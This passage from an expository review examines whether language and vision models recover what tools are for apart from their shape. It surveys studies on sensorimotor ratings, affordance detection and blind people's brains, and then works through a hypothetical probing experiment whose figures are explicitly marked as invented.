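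None of this shows that a network has information about drinking. A cow mug still has a handle and an opening, so a network can use those parts to group it with other mugs. The design separates looking like an animal from being one, a much broader distinction than the one between mugs and jugs. A harder test would compare a mug, a milk jug and a money box that are all shaped like cows and differ only in their uses.

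### What text yields about handling

Writers often state what a tool is for but less often describe how it feels to use one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model still learns about how using a tool feels.

Xu and colleagues took 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is, had no direct connection with the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, and five were about parts of the body, including how much people experience the thing through actions of the hand and arm. The researchers gave four language models nearly the same instructions people had received and compared the models' ratings with people's.

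The models did best on the seven general scales, worse on the senses and worst on the body. To judge whether a model's ratings were as good as a person's, the researchers compared how well the model matched individual people with how well those people matched each other. The table gives this gap for hand and arm ratings, in standard deviations. A positive number means the model matched people less well than they matched each other.

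| Model | Training data | Gap on hand and arm ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 1.16 |
| PaLM | Text | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | −0.40 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 1.85 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.66 with the average human rating for hand and arm. The correlation was 0.88 on a separate set of ratings about grasping. Neither text-only model reached the human level on any of the five body scales.

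Xu and colleagues suggest that the weakness on movement may arise because people seldom describe movement in writing, or because movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, information about movement is not redundantly encoded, because it is missing from the text. The second is harder to apply to a model that only has to predict human ratings, since a model without hands could in principle learn from text which things people handle.

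They also asked whether training on images explains the better results. If it does, GPT-4 should have gained most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision, and it did. The strength of a scale's link with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains across the 18 scales, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that the correlation with people on the visual scale was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

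This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that its developer hasn't disclosed, and two later results count against the explanation. Xu and colleagues themselves found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, found a correlation of only −0.08 between people's visual ratings and those of GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images.

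Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings and used RSA to compare the model's distances between words with people's. Training on English ratings raised the score for English words from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, training on them also raised agreement on the body scales, from 0.11 to 0.35.

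That last result is interesting, because nobody had given the model any ratings of movement. It suggests that the model already had some information about handling that it didn't use when asked for a rating. The alternative is that things people touch are also things they pick up, so the model could improve on one scale by learning the other. (The paper's figure for the untuned model on the hand scale is no help, since it appears as 0.51 in one passage and 0.14 in another.)

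A model's poor ratings don't prove that it lacks the information internally. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) shows this for abstract concepts. The 21 language models it tested listed noticeably different properties from those people list, but it also found interpretable features inside the Gemma models related to the senses, inner states and social life.

A more basic limit is that the hand scale measures how much people handle something, not why, so hammers and screwdrivers would both score high. The correlation over 4,442 words mostly depends on separating things like hammers from things like justice, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a text model can tell one tool's purpose from another's. Rating words in isolation also brings back the problem of ambiguous tool names such as "file". *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* provides ratings for ambiguous words in context, which would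 avoid this problem.

In a commentary on the 2025 study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*) ask how much sensory information language already contains. If it contains a lot, a text model's success at capturing how objects are handled wouldn't show that it represents handling separately from form. The model may have learned that people hold long, thin things with handles.

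### What images yield about use

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for someone, such as lifting it, sitting on it or cutting with it. Researchers have tried to infer affordances from photographs, often for use in robotics, but their main results don't come from vision-only encoders.

*Flexible Tool Selection through Low-dimensional Attribute Alignment of Vision and Language* (Hao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the question about tools. Thirty people rated 115 tools on 13 attributes. Six describe form (such as elongation and hardness), four describe handling (graspability, involvement of the hand, force and extension of the body), and three describe feelings about the tool. The researchers froze image networks trained on ImageNet labels and trained a small extra network to predict the ratings from photographs. A second system predicted the same ratings from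 short task descriptions. The combined system chose a tool by picking the photograph whose predicted attributes best matched those predicted from the task description.

It chose correctly from ten photographs 74% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A language model that had to pick the tool by name was correct 20% of the time. GPT-4o, which processes the photographs and the text together, scored 67% or 73%, depending on the instructions.

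The 74% result is much weaker evidence that photographs reveal use than it appears. All photographs of a given tool, such as a broom, had the same 13 ratings, and the test used new photographs of the same 115 tools. The image system therefore only had to recognize the tool and recall its ratings. Its 96% accuracy on individual attributes is what one would expect from good recognition. The language side had similar help, because Google's Gemini had written the task descriptions from the same ratings.

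The attributes also leave out what the tools are for, so none of them distinguishes cutting from fastening. Removing elongation, which describes only shape, lowered the image system's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, nearly as much as removing hand involvement did.

Hao and colleagues motivate the study with a good example of an object's use not matching its category: someone without a broom sweeps up coffee grounds with a paintbrush. But such substitutions earned no credit in the test, because only the tool for which Gemini had written the description counted as correct. For a description of a papermaker spreading pulp across a screen, the correct answer was a broom.

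Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, did test new objects. Their system, A4D, starts from CLIP. For an affordance such as "movable", it takes the text vector for the word, *z*₁, and the vector for its opposite, *z*₀, and draws a line between them. An image with vector *z* then gets a position on the line,

λ = ⟨*z* − *z*₀, *z*₁ − *z*₀⟩ / ‖*z*₁ − *z*₀‖²,

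which is 0 at the opposite and 1 at the affordance. The system answers yes if λ is above one half. Siva and colleagues improved the fit by training on a small set of labelled photographs.

| | Familiar objects | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar affordances, CLIP without further training | 48% | 59% |
| Familiar affordances, A4D | 94% | 86% |
| New affordances, A4D | 61% | 61% |

The 86% is the most encouraging result so far for images. A4D had no labels for those kinds of object, so it couldn't have succeeded by recognizing them and recalling the answer. When Siva and colleagues trained only the text side and left the image encoder unchanged, A4D still reached 84% on new kinds of object. The image vectors must therefore have carried the information before the extra training, even though plain CLIP scored close to chance.

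However, the captions in CLIP's training data often mention what people are doing with things. The affordances were also broad physical ones, such as movable, graspable and supportable, which depend heavily on form. Wheels and a flat top are good signs that a robot can push a cart and put things on it, even if the viewer doesn't know the cart is for shopping.

The drop to 61% for new affordances is hard to interpret. One of the comparison models was right only 18% of the time on new affordances of familiar objects, so reversing all its answers would have scored 82%. Most questions evidently had the same correct answer, so a model could score well by always giving it. In a separate test, just 16 labelled examples raised accuracy on a held-out affordance from about 70% to over 92%.

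Researchers can also mistake a model's descriptions of use for knowledge of use. Farzulla earlier asked vision-language models to describe the same photographs from the point of view of a chef, a security guard and others, and interpreted the differences as a hidden structure of functions. Farzulla withdraws that interpretation in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The apparent "chef" dimension came largely from blank answers, which made up 238 of the 360 chef responses in the analysis. In a new experiment with two models, changing the viewer's role didn't reliably change the answers more than rewording the question did.

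### People who have never seen a tool

People born blind use hammers and corkscrews but learn about them without sight. If their brains represent tools as a category in the way sighted people's brains do, then people can form that category without seeing tools.

In sighted people, the part of the ventral cortex nearer the midline tends to respond more to artifacts, and the part further out more to animals. In 2009, Mahon and colleagues found the same layout in people born blind. They suggested that innate connections to other brain regions could produce it without visual experience. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* reviews this work and notes that several other groups have questioned how specific the layout is to these categories, even in sighted people.

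Peelen and colleagues reported in 2013 that the brain's left lateral occipitotemporal cortex also responds selectively to tools in people born blind. *Left occipitotemporal cortex contributes to the discrimination of tool-associated hand actions* takes this as a sign that the region processes the actions associated with tools and not only their appearance. The finding doesn't by itself separate use from form, because blind people know the shapes of tools by touch. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people identified common objects, such as a shoe and a water bottle, with their hands. In both groups, this strongly activated the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to object shape.

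Later work extends the finding beyond tools. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports specialized responses in blind people for living things and for events such as sparkling and glowing. Artifacts are therefore not unusual in this respect. This is mildly reassuring for the redundancy argument, but it also means that the tool results may not reveal much about purposes.

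A rival account of all such findings is that, without visual input, cortex that normally handles vision may take on quite different work, so activity in the same place needn't carry the same information. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* gives this account as background to its comparison of the category responses that sounds and pictures evoke in blind and sighted people. Comparing detailed patterns of activity, as that study's approach allows, is therefore better than comparing locations.

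Blind people lack sight, but they grow up with the same language as everyone around them, handle the same objects, and want to do the same things with them. At most, their case shows that language, touch and human purposes together are enough without sight, which leaves open whether language alone is enough. A text-only model, unlike a blind person, has never held anything, and this matters because Xu and colleagues found language models weakest on movement.

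### Whether each channel alone reveals use

Some information about use can almost certainly be recovered from text. For example, a language model can repeat the fact that staplers fasten paper, which appears in shop listings and manuals. The studies do not establish how much this information affects where a model places a stapler when form and setting are held constant. The text-only results on handling are poor, and the one study that matched tools to tasks used attributes that people had chosen.

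No study described here shows that a vision-only model can recover an object's use separately from its form. Hao and colleagues tested familiar tools with a network trained on labels, and Siva and colleagues used an encoder trained on captions. The success with new kinds of object makes it plausible that a vision-only model would get the broad physical possibilities right, because a sharp edge or a flat top is visible and limits how the object can be used. It is much less certain that such a model would recover purposes that are barely visible in an object's form.

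The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could train a simple classifier on the outputs of a fixed vision-only encoder to predict what some tools are used for, then test it on other tools that look alike and appear in similar settings but have different uses. Until somebody does this, agreement between a text model and an image model about hammers is better evidence that text and images both record the shape of hammers than that both record what hammers are for.

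## A worked test and how to read its outcomes

A single test can combine the missing experiment on use with the agreement scores. The test described here is hypothetical, and all its results are invented. Any figure from a real study appears with the study's name.

### Objects and models

The experimenter chooses 40 kinds of artifact, five for each of eight purposes: fastening, piercing, cutting, cleaning, measuring, lighting, carrying and digging. The fasteners, for example, are the stapler, paper clip, clothes peg, safety pin and belt buckle. The 40 natural kinds form eight groups of five by common descent. One group is rodents, including the porcupine and beaver, and another includes the hedgehog, mole and shrew.

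Each kind has 20 photographs on plain backgrounds and 20 sentences. The sentences name the object without mentioning its use, as in "the stapler is on the second shelf", because a sentence like "it joins sheets of paper" would give away the answer. Some names, such as "hole punch", still partly reveal the purpose, so the experimenter repeats the analysis without those objects. For the agreement scores, the experimenter averages each model's vectors over the 20 photographs or sentences for each kind. This groups the staplers together in advance, but it doesn't group them with other fasteners, which is the category under test.

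Each kind is also the target of one triplet, in which one option shares the target's function and the other shares its form. For the stapler, these options are the paper clip and the hole punch. For natural kinds, a biological relative replaces the option with the same function, so the porcupine's options are the beaver, which is also a rodent, and the hedgehog, which only looks similar.

The test uses three trained models:

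- a language model trained on text from which the experimenter has removed captions;
- a self-supervised image model trained only on images without visible text;
- a jointly trained model as a positive control, meaning a model that ought to pass if the test works at all.

Screening the images is practical. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* did it by asking a small multimodal model whether each image contained readable text.

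Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, give a strong reason for screening. They rendered words as images and found each word's ten nearest neighbours among 1,560 others. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of countries had their capital among the ten, compared with at most one country in sixty in the DINOv2 models. In DINOv3-H, one of the two largest, more than half of the 200 rendered object names tested were closer to photographs of the named object than to photographs of any of 999 other classes. Gjølbye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had learned this from the scenes around words or from other writing in the images. DINOv3-H was trained to imitate the larger, seven-billion-parameter model, so choosing a smaller model isn't a reliable way to avoid the problem.

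CLIP would be a poor positive control, since its image and text vectors agree less than those of the best separately trained pairs. A better choice is Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which scored above all the separate pairs in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*

### Recovering the purposes of new objects

In the first analysis, the experimenter trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on each model's vectors separately to predict an object's purpose. In each of five rounds, the experimenter trains the probe on four of the five kinds of artifact for each purpose and tests it on the fifth, so that each kind is tested once. Random guessing would get 5 of the 40 artifacts right on average, and 10 or more only about one time in fifty.

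| Source of the vectors (all results invented) | Artifacts classified correctly, out of 40 | Natural kinds classified correctly, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 31 | 34 |
| Image model | 18 | 27 |
| Joint model, given photographs | 29 | 33 |
| Untrained image network | 7 | 9 |
| People's ratings of form, with no model | 11 | 14 |

The probe must be tested on new kinds of object, not just new photographs. The training set in each round has 640 photographs of 32 kinds. If the vectors have 1,024 entries, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of those photographs perfectly, even a random one.

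*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends measuring this with a control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. A good probe is selective, with high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control. Here the control would sort the 40 artifacts into eight random groups of five. On new photographs of familiar kinds, the probe might get 97% right for purposes and 95% for random groups (invented figures). That would mean it was identifying each kind of object, such as a stapler, and applying a memorized label. On new kinds, it should do no better than chance on the random groups, and if it does better, something is wrong with the procedure.

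The image model's score of 18 is well above guessing and above the untrained network's score. It is also seven objects higher than the 11 from form ratings, but that lead could partly reflect how crude the ratings are.

The triplets are a better check because the option with a different function looks more like the target. Using whole vectors, the language model places the target closer to the same-function option in 29 of the 40 artifact triplets, while the image model does so in only 12 (both figures are invented). The experimenter then compares the objects in each triplet using only the eight purpose scores from a probe trained without those objects. On these scores, the image model places the target closer to the same-function option in 27 triplets. If the triplets were independent, guessing would get 27 or more right about one time in fifty. The image model's vectors therefore contain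 information about purpose, but form has more influence on the distances between them.

A low probe score would have been harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that high accuracy shows the information is present, but low accuracy may mean either that it is absent or that the probe isn't expressive enough. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a probe has to be to do so. If a linear probe fails, the experimenter should try a more flexible one with the same control task. But more flexible probes need more training objects, and 32 may be too few.

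### Agreement before and after removing form

The second analysis compares the language model with the image model on the 40 artifacts alone. With *k* = 5, the neighbour score is 0.24, against 0.13 by chance. RSA over the 780 pairs of artifacts is 0.42. (Both scores are invented.)

Next, the experimenter removes the part of the agreement that form predicts. Suppose that similarity in people's form ratings correlates at 0.45 with the language model's similarities and at 0.70 with the image model's. The partial correlation between the models is then

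(0.42 − 0.45 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.16.

That looks like modest agreement beyond form, but people's ratings contain noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise. Correcting the two correlations for reliability changes the result a great deal:

| Reliability of the form ratings (invented) | Agreement left after removing form |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.16 |
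| 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often this problem produces false findings. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, with no direct link between the two. Controlling for the actual temperature removed the correlation. Controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a significant correlation in 92% of 10,000 simulations. A larger sample makes the error more likely, because the analysis becomes better at detecting the confounder's leftover effect. Adding more tools to the test would therefore not solve the problem. The experimenter needs better form ratings or a statistical model that accounts for their noise.

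Removing form can also remove too much. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* used tools and foods selected so that elongation wouldn't distinguish them, but people's ratings of the objects' similarity in shape still correlated strongly with their ratings of similarity in type. If purpose and form are that closely related in the 40 artifacts, subtracting form also subtracts some real agreement about purpose. A partial correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that the models disagree about purpose, and the triplets should carry more weight.

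### Shuffles and the ceiling

To test the neighbour score of 0.24, the experimenter shuffles the pairing of sentences with photographs 999 times, among the artifacts only. Suppose 5% of the shuffled scores exceed 0.18 and only one reaches 0.24. Gröger and colleagues count the real pairing as one of the shuffles, which gives a *p*-value of (1 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.002. A score this high is very unlikely to arise by chance, but the agreement is small, with a calibrated score of (0.24 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.07.

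Suppose the same-modality ceiling is 0.55, taken from whichever pair is less similar, two image models or two text models. The raw score is 44% of that ceiling, but two unrelated models would reach 23%. If the shuffles for the ceiling pair give the same threshold, the ceiling's calibrated score is 0.45, and the calibrated agreement between text and images is only 16% of that. For natural kinds, an invented raw score of 0.33, a ceiling of 0.57 and the same threshold give a calibrated agreement of 38% of the ceiling. On this measure, the models agree less about artifacts than about natural kinds, although an experimenter would need several sets of objects to be confident of the difference.

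Two models with similar architectures can have a high ceiling before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The experimenter should therefore also compute the ceiling for untrained copies. The ceiling might also miss all the information about purpose that two image models share, if they encode it in ways that don't match, like the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on hard tasks.

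### Four outcomes

The three models and the probes can produce four main patterns.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Both models recover the purposes and agree | Text and images both carry the category, and training led to similar arrangements | Leakage, and whether form explains the agreement |
| Both recover the purposes but arrange the objects differently | Text and images both carry the category, but the models don't share an arrangement | Whether both probes also succeed on the triplets |
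| Only one recovers them | One channel may lack the category, or one model or probe may be too weak | Whether the joint model succeeds with the same inputs |
| Neither recovers them | Very little, until some other model or a person succeeds with the same materials | The photographs, the sentences and the probe |

The invented results are closest to the second outcome. Both probes recovered purposes for new objects, but the models' neighbours for each artifact overlapped only slightly.

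This outcome still supports redundancy, which only requires that each channel alone be enough to determine the category. It counts against a different claim, that separately trained models will arrange artifacts similarly.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that models with almost identical predictions can have very different representations. In a simplified version of their construction, a model places the eight purposes at equal angles around a circle and represents each object by a unit vector pointing at its purpose. The model scores each purpose by the inner product of that vector with a readout vector of length 30. It then gives the correct purpose a probability of about 0.9997, whatever the order of the purposes around the circle. One model could have fastening next to piercing and another could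 have it next to lighting, and their predictions would be practically the same. Longer readout vectors bring the predictions even closer together without moving the objects.

Nielsen and colleagues also found large differences between real image classifiers that performed about equally well. Their theorem is about models that choose among the same outputs, so it applies to a text model and an image model only by analogy. But real text and image models seem to differ in a similar way. The language models that Koepke and colleagues tested ordered the items within ImageNet classes almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across families, while image models ordered them differently.

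The third outcome can be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025), self-supervised image models performed near chance when researchers tried to match their arrangement of THINGS objects to people's, while CLIP and models trained on labels did better. The paper argues that purely visual models have trouble capturing conceptual relationships without language. That may be right, but the researchers compared arrangements and didn't train a probe, so the image models could still have encoded the categories. The paper also acknowledges that training data and architecture may have affected the results.

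If the image model fails here but the joint model succeeds with the same photographs, the photographs must contain enough information for a model that has learned about the objects elsewhere. The joint model may have recognized the stapler and recalled its purpose from text. A fairer comparison uses unfamiliar tools, such as obsolete farm implements. If people who have never seen them can work out their purposes from the photographs, the image model is probably too weak. If they can't, the photographs probably lack the information, although other photographs of the same tools in use might supply it.

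When neither model succeeds, the experimenter should suspect the test first. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Trained networks probably don't encrypt their representations this way, but a system that did could use a category perfectly while an ordinary probe failed to detect it.

### How separation changes the strength of evidence

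Removing captions and visible text costs a lot of data and computing. Bayes' rule shows what the experimenter gets in return. The odds that a category is redundantly encoded, after the models agree, are

odds before × P(agreement if redundant) / P(agreement if not redundant).

Suppose redundancy has a 50% probability before the test, and the models would agree with probability 0.9 if it were present. If leakage is common, they might agree with probability 0.7 even without redundancy. Agreement would raise the probability of redundancy from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%. If careful separation lowers the 0.7 to 0.2, the same agreement would raise it to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

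| Chance of agreement without redundancy (invented) | Probability of redundancy if the models agree | Probability of redundancy if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, with leakage | 56% | 25% |
| 0.2, after separation | 82% | 11% |

It would take six independent leaky tests, all showing agreement, to provide as much evidence as one separated test. Such tests would rarely be independent. If every image model learned from captions, the same leak could explain every result.

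The 0.9 is probably too high, since the second outcome is a real possibility. If redundancy leads to agreement only half the time, agreement in the separated test raises the probability of redundancy to 71%, and disagreement lowers it only to 38%. This is another reason to run the probes first, because they test recoverability directly.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of agreement without redundancy, because it depends on the rival explanation. Someone who thinks captions cause the agreement should treat agreement in a test without captions as strong evidence of redundancy. Someone who thinks it comes from how people stage photographs and choose what to write about would expect agreement with or without captions, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. For that person, agreement raises a 50% probability of redundancy to only 53%, however carefully the experimenter has screened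 the files.

### Conclusions that a positive result doesn't license

Suppose the test goes as well as possible. Both models recover the purposes of new artifacts, succeed on the triplets and agree almost as much as two image models do, with no sign of leakage. Four further conclusions would still not follow.

- *A learner of non-human data would form the category.* Both models learned from human records, so the test gives no information about a model trained only on ocean currents.
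- *A learner would use the category in its reasoning.* A probe can find information that the model ignores.
- *A learner would draw the same boundaries.* The 40 artifacts are mostly clear examples of their purposes. Two models could both separate fasteners from cutting tools and still differ from people about a zip or a staple remover. They could even agree with each other on a boundary that no human word describes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that independently trained systems might converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate description.
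- *A learner would share the purpose behind the category.* Predicting that people use staplers to fasten paper doesn't require wanting any paper fastened. A burglar understands very well what locks are for.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) provides direct experimental evidence for the second point. Huang and Chang trained an image model to count simple shapes, then swapped some of its internal vectors between images with different counts. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the objects' vectors with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those vectors didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet swapping the vectors could change the answer. The experiment used one model and a very artificial task. However, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that removed the information a probe had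 found and measured the effect on behaviour. In that work, the probe's performance didn't reliably indicate how much the information mattered.

To find out whether a model uses a category, an experimenter therefore has to change the model's internal vectors and observe the effect. Murphy and Brostow did this for object names in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They steered classifiers, and they also rotated a word's vector from a text-only language model into the text input of an image generator, which then drew the new object instead of the one in the prompt. An experimenter could try the same with purposes by moving the image model's vector for a hole punch towards the fasteners and checking whether the model's predictions about hidden parts of the picture change as they would for a stapler. That result would show that the model uses the distinction for that prediction,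 but not that it would use it for planning or choosing a tool.
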